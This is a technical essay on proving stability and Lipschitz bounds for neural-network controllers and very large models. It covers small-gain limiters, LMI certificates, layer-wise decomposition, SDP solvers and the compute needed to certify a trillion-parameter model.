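Nobody can compute the gain of a frontier model, and it may not have a finite one. But engineers can impose a bound by placing a limiter between the model and the rest of the loop. At each step, if the model's output is more than 1.5 times as long as its input, the limiter shrinks the output to that length and keeps its direction. For example, if the input has length 2 and the output has length 10, the limiter shrinks the output to length 3. Since the bound holds at every step, it also holds for the sums over time. The limiter works without the model's weights, and the certificate stays valid when someone retrains or replaces the model.

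*MAD* (Furieri, Shenoy and colleagues, 2025) introduces a more flexible version of this for learned controllers, splitting each command into a magnitude and a direction. Any neural network can choose the direction, as a vector of length at most 1. The magnitude comes from a separate component that has built-in stability and reacts to disturbances. It estimates these disturbances by comparing the measured state with the state predicted by a model of the machine. If that model is exact, every stabilizing controller can take this form. In practice, no known family of networks covers every stable magnitude component, so the method can't represent some of these controllers.

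If the model of the machine is inexact, they prove stability under a condition much like the one in the small-gain example. The gain of the magnitude component must stay below

1 / (gain of the modelling error × (gain of the machine + 1)).

For a modelling error with gain 0.1 and a machine with gain 4, the limit is 1/(0.1 × 5) = 2. With a worse model of the machine, the controller must react more weakly. The machine must also be stable on its own or have a simple controller that stabilizes it.

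Several related designs put the guarantee in the same place. *Distributed Control of Network Systems* (2025) applies the same split between magnitude and direction to graph neural networks, which control many connected subsystems at once. *Enforcing robust control guarantees within neural network policies* (2020) adjusts the network's output at every instant to meet a known stability condition, such as requiring an energy-like quantity to keep falling fast enough. In *React to Surprises* (2025), every controller in the permitted class stabilizes the loop, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the training algorithm, the reward or the data.

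The loss in performance depends on the task. Furieri and colleagues simulated two vehicles that had to pass through a narrow corridor without colliding. Their controllers did about as well as an ordinary neural network, even from starting positions not used in training. But the controllers had only about 1,900 parameters, so the result is weak evidence about large models.

A plain limiter is more restrictive. When the input has length 0.1, the output can have length at most 0.15, even if a stronger early response would prevent trouble later. When the input is zero, the output is too, so the model can't initiate an action or hold a steady force against a constant load. In the design of Furieri and colleagues, an extra term set by the starting state gives the controller some freedom to act without a disturbance, but that action must fade over time for the sum of its squares to be finite.

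The limiter also leaves the incremental gain unbounded. Like a Lipschitz bound, the incremental gain compares two runs and measures how much the outputs differ for a given difference in the inputs. With a limit of 1.5, a model may output 3 when its input is 2 and −3 when its input is 2.01. Both outputs are within the limit, but the output has changed 600 times as much as the input. Two runs with nearly the same disturbance can therefore take very different paths, although both satisfy the fourfold bound. The limiter cannot prevent this because it acts only on the current run. To bound the incremental gain in the docking example, Wang and colleagues needed a Lipschitz bound on the network, which they computed from its weights.

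### A stable loop can carry out a bad decision

Certifying the control loop doesn't establish that the model's decisions are good. Suppose a language model supervises a building's heating and mistakenly sets the target to 35°C. A certified controller will bring the building smoothly to 35°C. An engineer can forbid targets above 25°C, but this requires knowing in advance which targets are bad, and a wrong target of 24°C would still pass.

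Du and Chan treat such mistakes as disturbances. If the inner loop tolerates disturbances, and the error in the model's settings is very likely to stay within some bound, the system should settle within a range that depends on that bound. They call this "a design template, not a theorem", and they report that formal stability proofs for loops with language models are still largely missing. An engineer can bound the model's error by restricting the permitted settings, but the bound will be only as tight as the restriction.

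For software agents, the corresponding problem is deciding which actions are dangerous. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no program can block every dangerous program without also blocking some harmless ones, when the danger lies in what the programs compute. A guard can still be safe if it blocks some harmless programs, just as the limiter cuts some large but harmless commands. Moon and Varshney avoid the difficulty by checking actions from a fixed list and assuming that the agent can affect the outside world only through those actions. If one of the actions is to run a script the model wrote, the script may have effects that bypass the list. A guard would then have to judge the script itself, which is the case the theorem covers.

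Moon and Varshney acknowledge that containment verification does not cover truthfulness or deception. Another small component, a classifier that reads the model's text and flags what is harmful, might help cover them, but *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) proves properties only of such a classifier's head, the small final part that turns a language model's internal numbers into a label. The proof leaves out the large language model that produces those numbers, which a guarantee about the text itself would have to cover. When the method finds numbers that the head mislabels, nobody can translate them back into a prompt.

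The small-gain argument is also hard to apply to text, because it needs signals with a measurable size, such as thrust or temperature, and a paragraph of advice has no such size. Du and Chan face this problem with agents that coordinate in ordinary language, and ask what "the quantization error of a sentence" would be, meaning the error from rounding a signal to a limited set of values. Placing the guarantee in a small component therefore works best for models that steer machines or call a fixed set of tools, and does much less for a model whose answers people read and act on.

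## The case that structure can carry certificates to much larger systems

When people act on a model's answers, the guarantee has to cover the model itself. Several research groups think such guarantees can reach models much larger than the largest certified so far, provided that engineers design the model with the proof in mind. Ian Manchester's group at the University of Sydney builds networks whose weights automatically satisfy an LMI. Matt Fredrikson's group at Carnegie Mellon University trains classifiers whose Lipschitz bounds are easy to compute. Yuezhu Xu and S. Sivaranjani of Purdue University split a deep network's LMI into small pieces. Bin Hu of the University of Illinois has worked on both built-in and compositional bounds.

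The case rests on three arguments. First, a network can be designed to satisfy the inequality, so nobody has to run a solver after training. Second, the inequality for a layered network splits into pieces the size of one layer. Third, checking a certificate takes far less computation than finding one.

### Weights that satisfy the inequality by design

A number written as a square, p², is never negative, so an algorithm can adjust p freely. Similarly, a matrix written as PPᵀ is positive semidefinite for every P, because its quadratic form is |Pᵀv|². Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, write the LipSDP matrix in this form. Training adjusts the numbers that determine P, and a formula turns those numbers into the network's weights. Any values of those numbers give a network that satisfies a Lipschitz bound chosen in advance.

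Most choices of P would break the pattern of the LipSDP matrix, which links only neighbouring layers and has a diagonal block for each hidden layer. Wang and Manchester preserve this pattern with the Cayley transform, a formula that turns an unconstrained matrix into one with perpendicular columns of length 1.

In the smallest case, a layer with one input, one output and no activation function, the transform gives two numbers a and b with a² + b² = 1, and the layer's weight is 2ab. If a = cos θ and b = sin θ, the weight is sin 2θ. Training can move θ anywhere and the weight stays between −1 and 1, so the layer never increases the distance between two inputs. Every weight in that range corresponds to some θ.

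Wang and Manchester prove the corresponding result for whole networks. Their formula can produce every network that satisfies the LipSDP inequality for the chosen bound, including relu(x) + relu(−x) with a bound of 1. A scheme that limited each layer's gain to 1 would exclude those weights, since both layers have a gain of √2.

Earlier methods enforced the LMI during training through projections or penalty terms, which became a major bottleneck at around 1,000 neurons. The new formula needs only ordinary gradient training. Its main extra computation is inverting a matrix about as wide as the layer at each update, which doesn't grow with the amount of data per update. As a rough estimate, for a layer 10,000 neurons wide and a million tokens per update, the formula would add a few per cent to the layer's arithmetic.

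SLL, a layer that Alexandre Araujo, Bin Hu and colleagues designed in 2023, satisfies a smaller LMI that covers one layer at a time. The layer adds a correction to its input. With one input and one ReLU, it computes x − (2/w)·relu(wx + b). Its slope is 1 where the ReLU is off and 1 − 2 = −1 where the ReLU is on, so its Lipschitz constant is 1 for every nonzero w.

Fredrikson's group makes the boldest argument for designing models this way. In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) argue that "certification is primarily useful within the certified-training paradigm". Engineers can compute a global Lipschitz bound once, before deployment. To certify an answer, the system then only has to compare the margin with the bound. If the comparison fails, it can refuse to answer or call in a person.

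They also point out that training can choose among equally good functions, some of which are easier to certify than others. Suppose one class of inputs lies at x ≤ −1 and the other at x ≥ 1, and the sign of a score decides the class. The score x has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so at x = 1.5 the Lipschitz check certifies a radius of 1.5, the true distance to the boundary. The score 100x, cut off at −1 and 1, gives the same answers everywhere, but its Lipschitz constant is 100, so the check certifies a radius of only 0.01 at the same point.

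A theorem by Klas Leino, which Mangal and colleagues cite, generalizes the first score. Whenever some minimum distance separates the classes, some function classifies the data robustly, and the Lipschitz check gives the exact distance to that function's boundary. So accuracy, robustness and easy certification don't conflict in principle. But the theorem doesn't show that training will find such a function, and approximating it takes more capacity than learning a boundary that is only robust. The assumption that classes are separated also suits photographs of cats and dogs better than next-word prediction, where several words may be equally good.

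### Splitting the inequality layer by layer

If a network already exists, someone still has to deal with its LMI. In a plain feedforward network, each layer receives only the previous layer's output, which makes it possible to eliminate one layer at a time. Start with S₀ = ρI for the input. Then, for each hidden layer i with weights Wᵢ and multipliers Λᵢ, compute

Sᵢ = 2Λᵢ − ΛᵢWᵢSᵢ₋₁⁻¹WᵢᵀΛᵢ.

Every Sᵢ must be positive definite, meaning that vᵀSᵢv is positive for every nonzero v. For the last hidden layer, the matrix must also remain positive semidefinite after subtracting WᵀW, where W holds the output layer's weights. If these conditions hold, so does the whole LMI. Xu and Sivaranjani (2024) prove in *ECLipsE* that, for the strict form of the inequality, the small conditions hold if and only if the large one does.

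Suppose a chain has 1,000 layers with one ReLU each, and every weight, including the output weight, is 1. With ρ and all multipliers set to 1, each step gives 2 − 1 = 1. The output layer then subtracts 1 and leaves 0, so the chain's Lipschitz constant is at most 1. The calculation never needs the full matrix of 1,001 rows.

Each Sᵢ has as many rows as its layer has neurons, and the computer can discard it after the next step. Adding layers therefore adds steps but doesn't make any step bigger. Kimi K3 spreads its active neurons over 92 expert layers, so this split would shrink the largest piece about 92-fold, to about 55,000 neurons per token position. That figure is hypothetical, because a model with attention is not a plain chain of layers. The split is exact only for fixed multipliers, and choosing them one layer at a time, as Xu and Sivaranjani's fast algorithms do, can loosen the bound.

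Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024) reach a similar recursion in *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* by treating layers as moments in time. The network then looks like a system whose state changes at each step, which control engineers have long known how to analyse. Their version also covers convolutions, pooling and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

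For feedback loops, Wang and colleagues split the LMI into one inequality for the machine and one for the network, linked by a few shared matrices. They first use a recursion like the one above to summarize every layer of the network except the last. The remaining constraints have a row for each neuron in the last two layers and a few more for the rest of the loop. In their 5,000-layer test, the network needs about 100 rows instead of 250,000. The small-gain condition is a special case in which the shared matrices reduce to a single gain. General matrices can prove a tighter bound, but fixing the summary of the earlier layers in advance can still weaken the result.

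### Checking a certificate and finding one

Given the multipliers and a value of ρ, every entry of the LMI is a known number. All that remains is to test whether the matrix is positive semidefinite, and there are two standard ways to do this.

The first is factorization. The computer uses the top row to clear the first column, then repeats the process on the smaller remaining matrix. The number in the top left corner at each stage is called the pivot. If all the pivots are positive, the matrix is positive definite. For relu(x) + relu(−x), multipliers of 1.01 and ρ = 1.02 give pivots of 1.02, 0.0199 and 0.0199, so the certificate passes and proves a Lipschitz bound of √1.02, or about 1.01. With multipliers of 1 and ρ = 0.9, the claimed bound is too small, and the certificate fails at the second pivot, which is −0.11.

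The exact certificate, with ρ = 1 and multipliers of 1, has pivots of 1, 0 and 0. A rounding error could turn either zero into a small negative number. A careful checker therefore requires clearly positive pivots, which means accepting a slightly worse bound.

Finding the best multipliers takes much longer than checking a given set. A standard solver factorizes matrices of this size many times as it improves the multipliers, and it also has to compute how changes in all of them interact. The checker factorizes once, and can do it layer by layer. For a network of 100 layers with 10,000 neurons each, this recursion would take about 2 × 10¹⁴ multiplications, estimated from standard operation counts. Treating the matrix as if it were full would take about 3 × 10¹⁷, over a thousand times more.

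The other test computes the matrix's smallest eigenvalue, the lowest value of its quadratic form over all vectors of length 1. The matrix is positive semidefinite if that value is at least zero. Iterative methods estimate it by repeatedly multiplying the matrix by a vector. Each multiplication uses every weight about twice, so it takes about as much computation as one forward and one backward pass through the network. Because the estimates approach the true value from above, a negative estimate refutes the certificate, but a positive one doesn't prove it valid without a rigorous limit on the remaining error.

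Neither test depends on the source of the multipliers, which could be a solver, a formula or another neural network. A bad guess could never produce a false proof. A formula already gives multipliers for the norm-product bound, so the hard part is finding a tight certificate, and even there fast methods can help. On a small digit classifier, *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) improved the norm-product bound just by rescaling the neurons, closing more than half of the gap to the bound from an SDP method in about a tenth of the time.

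Fast checking therefore helps most when good multipliers exist but take a lot of computation to find. It doesn't help if even the best multipliers prove only a useless bound.

### One certificate for ten variables or a trillion

The cleanest example of a certificate that doesn't grow with the system is for a training algorithm, gradient descent. The algorithm looks for the minimum of a function by repeatedly moving against the gradient g, the direction of steepest increase. *Analysis and Design of Optimization Algorithms via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (Lessard, Recht and Packard, 2014) treats gradient descent as a feedback loop. The known part of the loop updates the variables, and the part described only by a constraint returns the gradient.

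Suppose that the function's curvature is at least 1 and at most 10 in every direction. The lower limit makes the function strongly convex, the upper limit makes it smooth, and their ratio, 10, is its condition number. Let e be the difference between the current point and the minimum. In one dimension, the gradient is zero at the minimum and changes at a rate between 1 and 10, so g lies between e and 10e. The numbers g − e and 10e − g therefore never have opposite signs. With more variables the corresponding fact is

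(g − e)·(10e − g) ≥ 0,

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results.

The best fixed step is 2/11, which changes e to e − (2/11)g. To prove that each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by at most c, it is enough to find a multiplier λ ≥ 0 for which

c²|e|² − |e − (2/11)g|² − λ(g − e)·(10e − g)

is never negative. With one variable, this is the LMI

```
[ c² − 1 + 10λ      2/11 − 11λ/2 ]
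[                                ]  ⪰  0
[ 2/11 − 11λ/2      λ − 4/121    ]
```

Setting λ = 4/121 and c = 9/11 makes all four entries zero, so the inequality holds. Each step therefore shrinks the distance to the minimum to at most 9/11 of its previous value, and 35 steps reduce it at least a thousandfold. No smaller factor holds for every such function, because if the curvature is 1 everywhere, then g = e and each step leaves exactly 1 − 2/11 = 9/11 of the distance.

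With a trillion variables, the full matrix has two trillion rows. The algorithm uses the same step size for every variable, and the constraint treats every variable alike. Placing the two rows for each variable next to each other therefore turns the matrix into a trillion copies of the two-by-two block above, with zeros everywhere else. If one block satisfies the condition, the full matrix does too. Lessard and colleagues prove that the full LMI has a solution only if the small one does.

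The certificate doesn't grow with the number of steps either, because a single inequality covers each step in turn. An earlier method by Yoel Drori and Marc Teboulle put every step into one SDP, which became laborious to solve beyond a few hundred steps.

Small certificates of this kind can also reveal real failures. The heavy-ball method speeds up gradient descent by adding part of the previous step to each new one. With the tuning that works best on quadratic functions, the LMI failed to certify it at condition numbers above about 18. Lessard and colleagues then built a one-variable function with a condition number of 25 on which the method never reaches the minimum.

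### Where repetition stops in a trained network

In a neural network's LMI, the weights take the place of the step size, and training gives each neuron different weights. The same calculation worked for every neuron in the chain of 1,000 identical ReLUs because all the weights were equal. In a trained network, the calculation for one layer proves nothing about the next. Splitting the LMI by layer keeps the pieces small, but each piece still needs its own check.

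Some repetition remains after training. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, and Pauli and colleagues use this to describe the whole layer with a single set of matrices. Similarly, the feed-forward parts of a language model apply the same weights to every token. If such a part has a Lipschitz bound at one position, the same bound holds for any number of positions together, because the squared changes add up. These parts would therefore need no larger certificate for a 10,000-token document than for a single token. This argument does not extend to attention, which mixes positions using weights that depend on the text.

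The gradient-descent result also depends on convexity, which the training losses of neural networks lack. If a loss has a second, worse minimum, the gradient g is zero there but e is not, so (g − e)·(10e − g) equals −10|e|², which is negative. This violates the constraint, and the conclusion also fails because gradient descent that starts at this point stays there. Later work on designing algorithms with IQCs, such as *Robust and structure exploiting optimization algorithms* (Michalowsky, Scherer and Ebenbauer, 2019), still assumes strongly convex functions with smooth gradients. Even a version for realistic losses would prove only that training converges, not how the trained model behaves.

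### What supporters of this view concede

The most important concession is that the model has to be built for certification. Mangal and colleagues exclude ordinary attention because it has no Lipschitz bound, and they warn that any looseness in the layers' bounds multiplies with depth. They hope that "Lipschitz transformers" might one day bring some security guarantees to language models, but in 2023 the modified forms of attention had not yet outperformed simpler networks. For existing networks, Pauli and colleagues described scaling SDP methods to deep state-of-the-art models as an open problem.

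The inequality also has to be able to express the property. According to *Neural network training under semidefinite constraints* (2022), the method covers any quadratic inequality that relates the difference between two inputs to the difference between their outputs. Nobody has written truthfulness in this form, but Lipschitz bounds have it, and so does the requirement Δx·Δf ≥ 0, which means that the output never moves against a change in the input.

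Recent work by Kuang, Xu, Sivaranjani and colleagues suggests that the structure may not have to be semidefinite. They replaced each ReLU with a pair of outputs, cos x and sin x. Since sin²x + cos²x = 1, the pair always responds to small changes in x with a gain of exactly 1, so the norm-product bound accumulates less slack. They then penalized that bound during training. On small digit-recognition tasks, their networks usually fitted the training data better than networks with SDP-based layers under the same Lipschitz limit. This supports designing networks for certification but weakens the case for using LMIs to do it.

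## Whether solvers and hardware can handle a frontier-size problem

If a model wasn't designed for certification, a solver still has to find its multipliers. If only the latest token may vary, computing power would probably not be an obstacle, because a few dozen of today's chips could do the arithmetic in a day or two. If any token in a 10,000-token document may vary, the same method would use about a thousandth of the computation of a large training run for every prompt. Both estimates assume that the solver converges, which experiments so far leave in doubt.

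### Interior-point methods

Standard SDP solvers use an interior-point method. The solver starts with multipliers that satisfy the inequality with room to spare. A penalty added to the objective grows without limit as the matrix nears the edge of the allowed set. The best bound lies on that edge, so the solver weakens the penalty in stages to let the solution move closer.

The matrix with t on its diagonal and 1 in the other two entries, which is positive semidefinite from t = 1 upwards, shows how this goes. Its determinant is t² − 1, so the solver minimizes

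t − μ·log(t² − 1),

where μ sets the strength of the penalty. The minimum lies at t = μ + √(μ² + 1), which is 2.41 for μ = 1, 1.105 for μ = 0.1 and 1.010 for μ = 0.01. Each tenfold cut in μ gains about one more correct digit, so the method needs few steps even for high accuracy.

To choose each step, the solver uses second derivatives, which for k unknowns fill a k-by-k table, and solving the resulting equations takes time proportional to k³. The SDP that Dathathri and colleagues set out to solve has about n² unknowns for n neurons, so the table has about n⁴ entries and each step takes time proportional to n⁶. They estimate that a network with 10,000 neurons would need about 10 petabytes of memory. Ten million neurons would need 10¹² times as much memory and 10¹⁸ times as much time per step, which rules the method out.

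LipSDP is less demanding because it has only one multiplier per neuron. As a rough estimate, a solver written specially for it would still need a dense table with ten million rows and ten million columns, and around 10²¹ multiplications per step. At eight bytes per number, the table would take 800 terabytes. About 5,600 of NVIDIA's H200 chips, with 142 GB of memory each, could hold it, so a single token position is not absurd. For a 10,000-token document, with 100 billion neurons, the table would take 80 billion terabytes.

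General-purpose software fails on much smaller problems. In *On the Scalability and Memory Efficiency of Semidefinite Programs*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) ran LipSDP with the commercial solver MOSEK. It took 55 seconds with a matrix of 1,041 rows and ran out of memory with one of 4,021 rows, on a server with 528 GB.

Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train large neural networks, don't help much with matrix factorization. Lu and Yang (2025), in *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions*, timed three basic operations on 383 test problems. When multiplying a sparse matrix by a vector, the GPU's advantage over an ordinary processor grew in proportion to the size of the problem. For Cholesky factorization, which interior-point methods rely on, the advantage didn't grow consistently with size, and for another common factorization the GPU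 had little or no advantage on average. To make good use of AI hardware, a solver therefore has to work by multiplying matrices and vectors.

### Replacing the inequality with an eigenvalue

First-order methods do this. They use slopes but no second derivatives, and they replace the matrix inequality with a penalty for violating it.

The network relu(x) + relu(−x) shows why such a penalty can still give a valid proof. Suppose a guess at ρ and the multipliers fails because the LipSDP matrix's smallest eigenvalue is −s, where s > 0. Adding s to each diagonal entry makes the matrix positive semidefinite but weakens the bound. Each neuron has an input weight of size 1, so its output never changes by more than the input does. The three added terms, one for the input and one for each neuron, total at most 3s|Δx|², so the network's Lipschitz constant is at most √(ρ + 3s).

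With both multipliers at 0.9, the original inequality fails for every ρ. But at ρ = 1 the smallest eigenvalue is −0.2, so the repair gives a valid bound of √1.6, or about 1.26. The eigenvector for that eigenvalue, (0, 1, 1), is the combination of changes that violates the inequality most. The solver raises the multipliers to reduce that violation. When they reach 1, the violation disappears and the bound is 1, the exact answer.

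The solver can therefore minimize ρ + 3s without enforcing the inequality. For a slightly different formulation, Wang, Hu and colleagues prove that this minimum gives the same bound as LipSDP for any feedforward network. Every intermediate value also gives a valid bound, so the solver can stop whenever the bound is good enough.

The drawback is slow convergence. With ρ fixed at 1, ρ + 3s is 1.6 when the multipliers are 0.9, 1 when they are 1, and about 1.2 when they are 1.1. Its graph has a sharp corner at the minimum. The slope stays steep right up to that corner, so it doesn't indicate when the minimum is close, and steps of a fixed size jump back and forth across the minimum. The steps therefore have to shrink, and in the worst case halving the error takes four times as many steps.

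These solvers find the eigenvector with the Lanczos algorithm, an iterative method of the kind that can also test a finished certificate. The algorithm needs only forward and backward passes through the network, so the computer never stores the full matrix, and memory use grows only linearly with the number of neurons.

### The 2020 solver on ordinary image classifiers

Dathathri and colleagues built their 2020 solver this way. It raised certified accuracy on handwritten digits from 0.4% to 87.8% for a network with about 10,000 neurons and 200,000 parameters, when each pixel could change by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. On two CIFAR-10 classifiers, the larger with two million parameters, it certified 39.6% and 32.8% of the images for changes of 2/255, compared with 5.8% and 2.2% for the linear relaxation.

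Beyond classification, they also tested whether a decoder, a network that turns a short list of numbers into an image, draws nearly the same digit when those numbers change slightly. Their solver proved this for changes about 50 times as large as those that interval arithmetic, the simplest kind of bound propagation, could handle.

Two of their checks suggest that the remaining weakness lies mostly outside the solver. On ten digit images and a network small enough for MOSEK, they measured how much of the gap between the proved bound and the best attack came from each source. On average, the SDP itself accounted for 0.80 and the first-order solver's failure to reach the optimum for only 0.10. The solver also needs a range for each neuron before it starts. Replacing interval arithmetic with a better way of computing those ranges helped them much more than a faster solver would have, raising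 certified accuracy on the same network from 83.0% to 91.2%, against a limit of 93.4% set by attacks.

That result comes from a network of about 1,000 neurons, and it may not hold for larger ones, where MOSEK cannot compute the true optimum for comparison. The computation was already heavy. A CIFAR-10 problem could take up to 150,000 steps. With Lanczos set to about 200 multiplications per step, that implies up to 30 million multiplications. The convolutional networks took up to three hours per problem on a single P100, a GPU from 2016.

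### LipDiff and the importance of the starting point

LipDiff, a solver by Wang, Hu and colleagues, applies the same idea to Lipschitz bounds. On the small network that MOSEK could handle, LipDiff gave a bound of 4.90, compared with 4.82 from MOSEK and 9.31 from the norm product. On a CIFAR-10 network with 1.3 million parameters and a matrix of 22,529 rows, it took 46 minutes to give a bound of 14.82, compared with 35.45 from the norm product.

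These results depend on where the solver starts. LipDiff normally starts from the multipliers that reproduce the norm-product bound and improves on them. Although the problem is convex, 2,000 steps weren't enough to reach a useful bound when Wang, Hu and colleagues started from random multipliers instead. The CIFAR-10 run ended at 1,732, almost 50 times the norm-product bound, and a run on a digit network ended at 2,202, compared with a norm-product bound of 24.79.

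LipDiff was also the first SDP-based method to reach AlexNet, a 2012 classifier for ImageNet, a collection of full-sized photographs. Wang, Hu and colleagues did not treat the network as one problem. They ran LipDiff on two parts of it and multiplied the results:

| Part of AlexNet | Rows in the matrix | Norm-product bound | LipDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three fully connected layers | 17,409 | 67.77 | 22.41 |
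| Last three convolutional layers | 140,609 | 2,886.73 | 2,354.77 |

Together the two reductions make the bound 73% smaller. Most of the gain comes from the smaller part, since the larger part improved by only 18%. The two new bounds still multiply to about 53,000, not counting the first two convolutional layers. With a Lipschitz bound that high, the guaranteed radius around an image is close to zero.

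The larger part would have beaten SDP-CROWN's record for size, since about 108,000 of its rows belong to neurons. But the matrix was too big to compute the eigenvalue exactly, so they estimated it with the Lanczos method, using 9,200 multiplications. Such an estimate can miss part of the violation, which would make the repair too small. So 2,354.77 is an estimate of a bound, not a certificate.

### Low-rank methods reach 170 million rows

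The largest SDPs that anyone has solved are far bigger than a frontier model's neuron count at one position. Every SDP comes as a pair of problems. Solving the first gives multipliers, which make up the proof, and solving the second gives a matrix X that describes the worst behaviour the constraints allow. The solvers used for the largest SDPs work on the second problem.

In the network relu(x) + relu(−x), raising x from 0 to 1 changes the input and the two neurons by (1, 1, 0) and the output by 1, which is the worst case. The matching X is the outer product of (1, 1, 0) with itself. One list of three numbers describes all nine entries, so X has rank 1. A matrix of rank r needs r such lists. Low-rank solvers store only the lists, as the columns of a matrix R with X = RRᵀ, and adjust R, which keeps X positive semidefinite. The problem in R is no longer convex, but if R has enough columns,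 its local minima are generally global.

In MaxCut, a standard test problem, the goal is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. The SDP version gives each point an arrow of length 1 and turns the arrows of linked points away from each other. For a triangle, the best arrows lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, so the matrix X has three rows but rank 2. The SDP's value is 2.25, but at most two links can run between the groups in an actual division.

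Han, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Low-Rank Factorization-Based Semidefinite Programming Algorithms on GPU*, took under 160 seconds to solve a MaxCut problem whose matrix variable, X, has 170 million rows. Storing X in full would take about 230 petabytes. Its low-rank factor R, with 20 columns, takes about 27 GB, which fits in the 80 GB of memory on one H100 chip.

The existing solver ran slower on a GPU than on an ordinary processor when it was moved over unchanged. It handled each constraint separately, and every separate operation on a GPU takes a little time to start. With 10,000 constraints, the startup time alone would exceed 200 seconds, for a problem that an ordinary processor solves in a few seconds. The new solver, cuLoRADS, combines all the constraints into one large multiplication and computes only the entries of X that appear in at least one constraint.

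*cuHALLaR* (Aguirre, Cifuentes and colleagues, 2025) went further on matrix completion, the task of filling in a table from a sample of its entries. The largest table had 3.2 million rows and 4.8 million columns. The SDP's matrix variable had 8 million rows, and there were 320 million constraints, one for each known entry. Solving it took 142 seconds on an H200 GPU.

### Why a network certificate of the same size is harder

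Ten million rows look modest beside these records, but the number of rows says little about difficulty. Aguirre and colleagues' own results make this plain:

| Problem | Rows | Rank of the solution | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix completion | 8,000,000 | 3 | 142 seconds |
| Stable set, highly regular graph | 8,388,608 | 2 | 84 seconds |
| Stable set, de Bruijn graph | 1,048,576 | 13 | 120 seconds |
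| Stable set, irregular graph | 48,837 | 172 | 2,187 seconds |
| Stable set, irregular graph | 25,181 | 190 | 1,951 seconds |

In the tests on stable sets, which are groups of points with no links among them, the irregular graph with 25,181 points took 23 times as long as the regular one with 8.4 million points. In the matrix-completion tests, the rank was low by design, because the experimenters made each table by multiplying two thin matrices and then hid most of the entries. No comparable low-rank structure is known for trained networks. A general theorem guarantees a solution of rank at most about √(2m) for m constraints, but for ten million constraints that limit is about 4,500.

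A solver can also run out of memory for reasons unrelated to the number of rows. cuLoRADS, which handled 170 million rows on MaxCut, ran out of memory on a stable-set problem with 32,768 rows. The objective in that problem involves every pair of points, and cuLoRADS needs it as an explicit list of entries. cuHALLaR instead uses a user-supplied routine that multiplies by the objective matrix, and it solved the same problem in three seconds. A network would also have to be supplied as a routine, which is possible because forward and backward passes are such routines.

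Those routines take far longer for a network than for a graph. The regular graph above has about 12 links per point. A dense trillion-parameter model (one that uses every parameter on every token) with ten million neurons has about 100,000 weights per neuron. A single multiplication therefore takes thousands of times as much work for the same number of rows.

The last difference is that X is the answer in matrix completion, where a small error in it does little harm, but for a network X describes only a suspected worst case. Even a nearly optimal X proves nothing about the network. The proof consists of the multipliers and a check that the smallest eigenvalue isn't negative. Han and colleagues run that check on the CPU because they knew of no fast GPU program for it, and on large problems they often prefer a setting that lets the solver stop without passing it. Aguirre and colleagues run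 the check on the GPU and use the eigenvalue to correct the multipliers as they go, much as LipDiff does. Their design looks easier to adapt to networks than Han's.

### Small eigenvalue errors grow with the network

The repair that keeps first-order bounds valid also loosens them, by an amount that grows with the number of neurons. In the formula of Dathathri and colleagues, a violation of size s raises the proved bound by about s/2 for each neuron. A violation of 0.0001 therefore adds 0.5 to the bound for a network with 10,000 neurons and 500 for one with ten million, while the margin between two classes may be a few units. To keep the addition at 0.5 for the larger network, the solver has to reduce the violation to 0.0000001.

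The precision a solver needs affects the choice of hardware. Double precision carries about 16 significant digits, single precision about seven, and the 16-bit formats common in AI three or fewer. A violation of one part in ten million is at the limit of single precision. The H200 performs about 34 trillion double-precision operations per second, but chip designers have been shifting chip area from double precision to the shorter formats used in training. Software can compute a double-precision product from several lower-precision ones, but this takes more operations. A solver could probably take its early steps in low precision, where a rough direction is enough, and switch to higher precision at the end.

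Rounding already causes trouble at small sizes. Wang, Hu and colleagues tried SCS, a general-purpose first-order solver, on three digit networks. When it stopped too early, it could return zero or infinity. On one network it gave a bound of 7.38 where MOSEK gave 7.43, and they could not tell whether the lower figure was valid. In *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) solve only one small SDP per layer but still test every solution before using it. If the test fails, their program uses a formula that gives a valid but weaker answer. They traced one source of failure to neurons that behave linearly over the whole input region. For these neurons, a larger multiplier never worsens the bound, so the solver may choose one far larger than the other entries in the matrix.

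Even with good multipliers, a bound needs a trustworthy final check. For every bound they reported, Dathathri and colleagues replaced the Lanczos estimate with an exact calculation. For a network with about 10,000 neurons, the exact calculation took five minutes instead of 0.1 seconds. For the decoder, it took two hours. The time grows with the cube of the number of matrix rows, so ten million rows would take over 9,000 years on the same computer.

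Factorizing the matrix layer by layer is much faster. If ten million neurons are spread over 92 layers in a plain chain, the check takes about 2 × 10¹⁷ multiplications, which one H200 could do in a few hours. But with 100 billion neurons and attention linking all the positions, each layer's block has about a billion rows, and the check takes about 2 × 10²⁹ multiplications. That is around two thousand times the number of operations in a 10²⁶-operation training run.

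The remaining option is to accept a tiny chance of error. Known theorems bound the error of a Lanczos estimate when the starting vector is random, and Dathathri and colleagues suggest using them for networks too large for an exact calculation. The result would not be a strict proof. But the chance of error would come from the checker's random numbers, not from an attacker's choice of input, and repeating the run with new random numbers would reduce it.

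### The computation for a trillion-parameter model

The amount of arithmetic a first-order solver would need depends mainly on how many times it multiplies by the matrix. LipDiff's CIFAR-10 run used 2,000 steps with 50 multiplications each, or 100,000 in all. The largest runs of Dathathri and colleagues allowed 30 million. Two million is close to the geometric mean of these two figures, so it serves as the central estimate.

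Each one uses every weight twice, and each use takes a multiplication and an addition, which makes four operations per weight and token. For a dense model with a trillion parameters and a 10,000-token document, the total is

4 × 10¹² weights × 10⁴ tokens × 2 × 10⁶ multiplications = 8 × 10²² operations,

or about 10²³. Training takes about six operations per parameter and token, so a run of 10²⁶ operations would train the same model on roughly 17 trillion tokens. Finding one certificate would take about a thousandth of that.

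| What may vary | Neurons | One vector in double precision | Full matrix | Operations for two million multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest token only | 10 million | 80 megabytes | 800 terabytes | 8 × 10¹⁸ |
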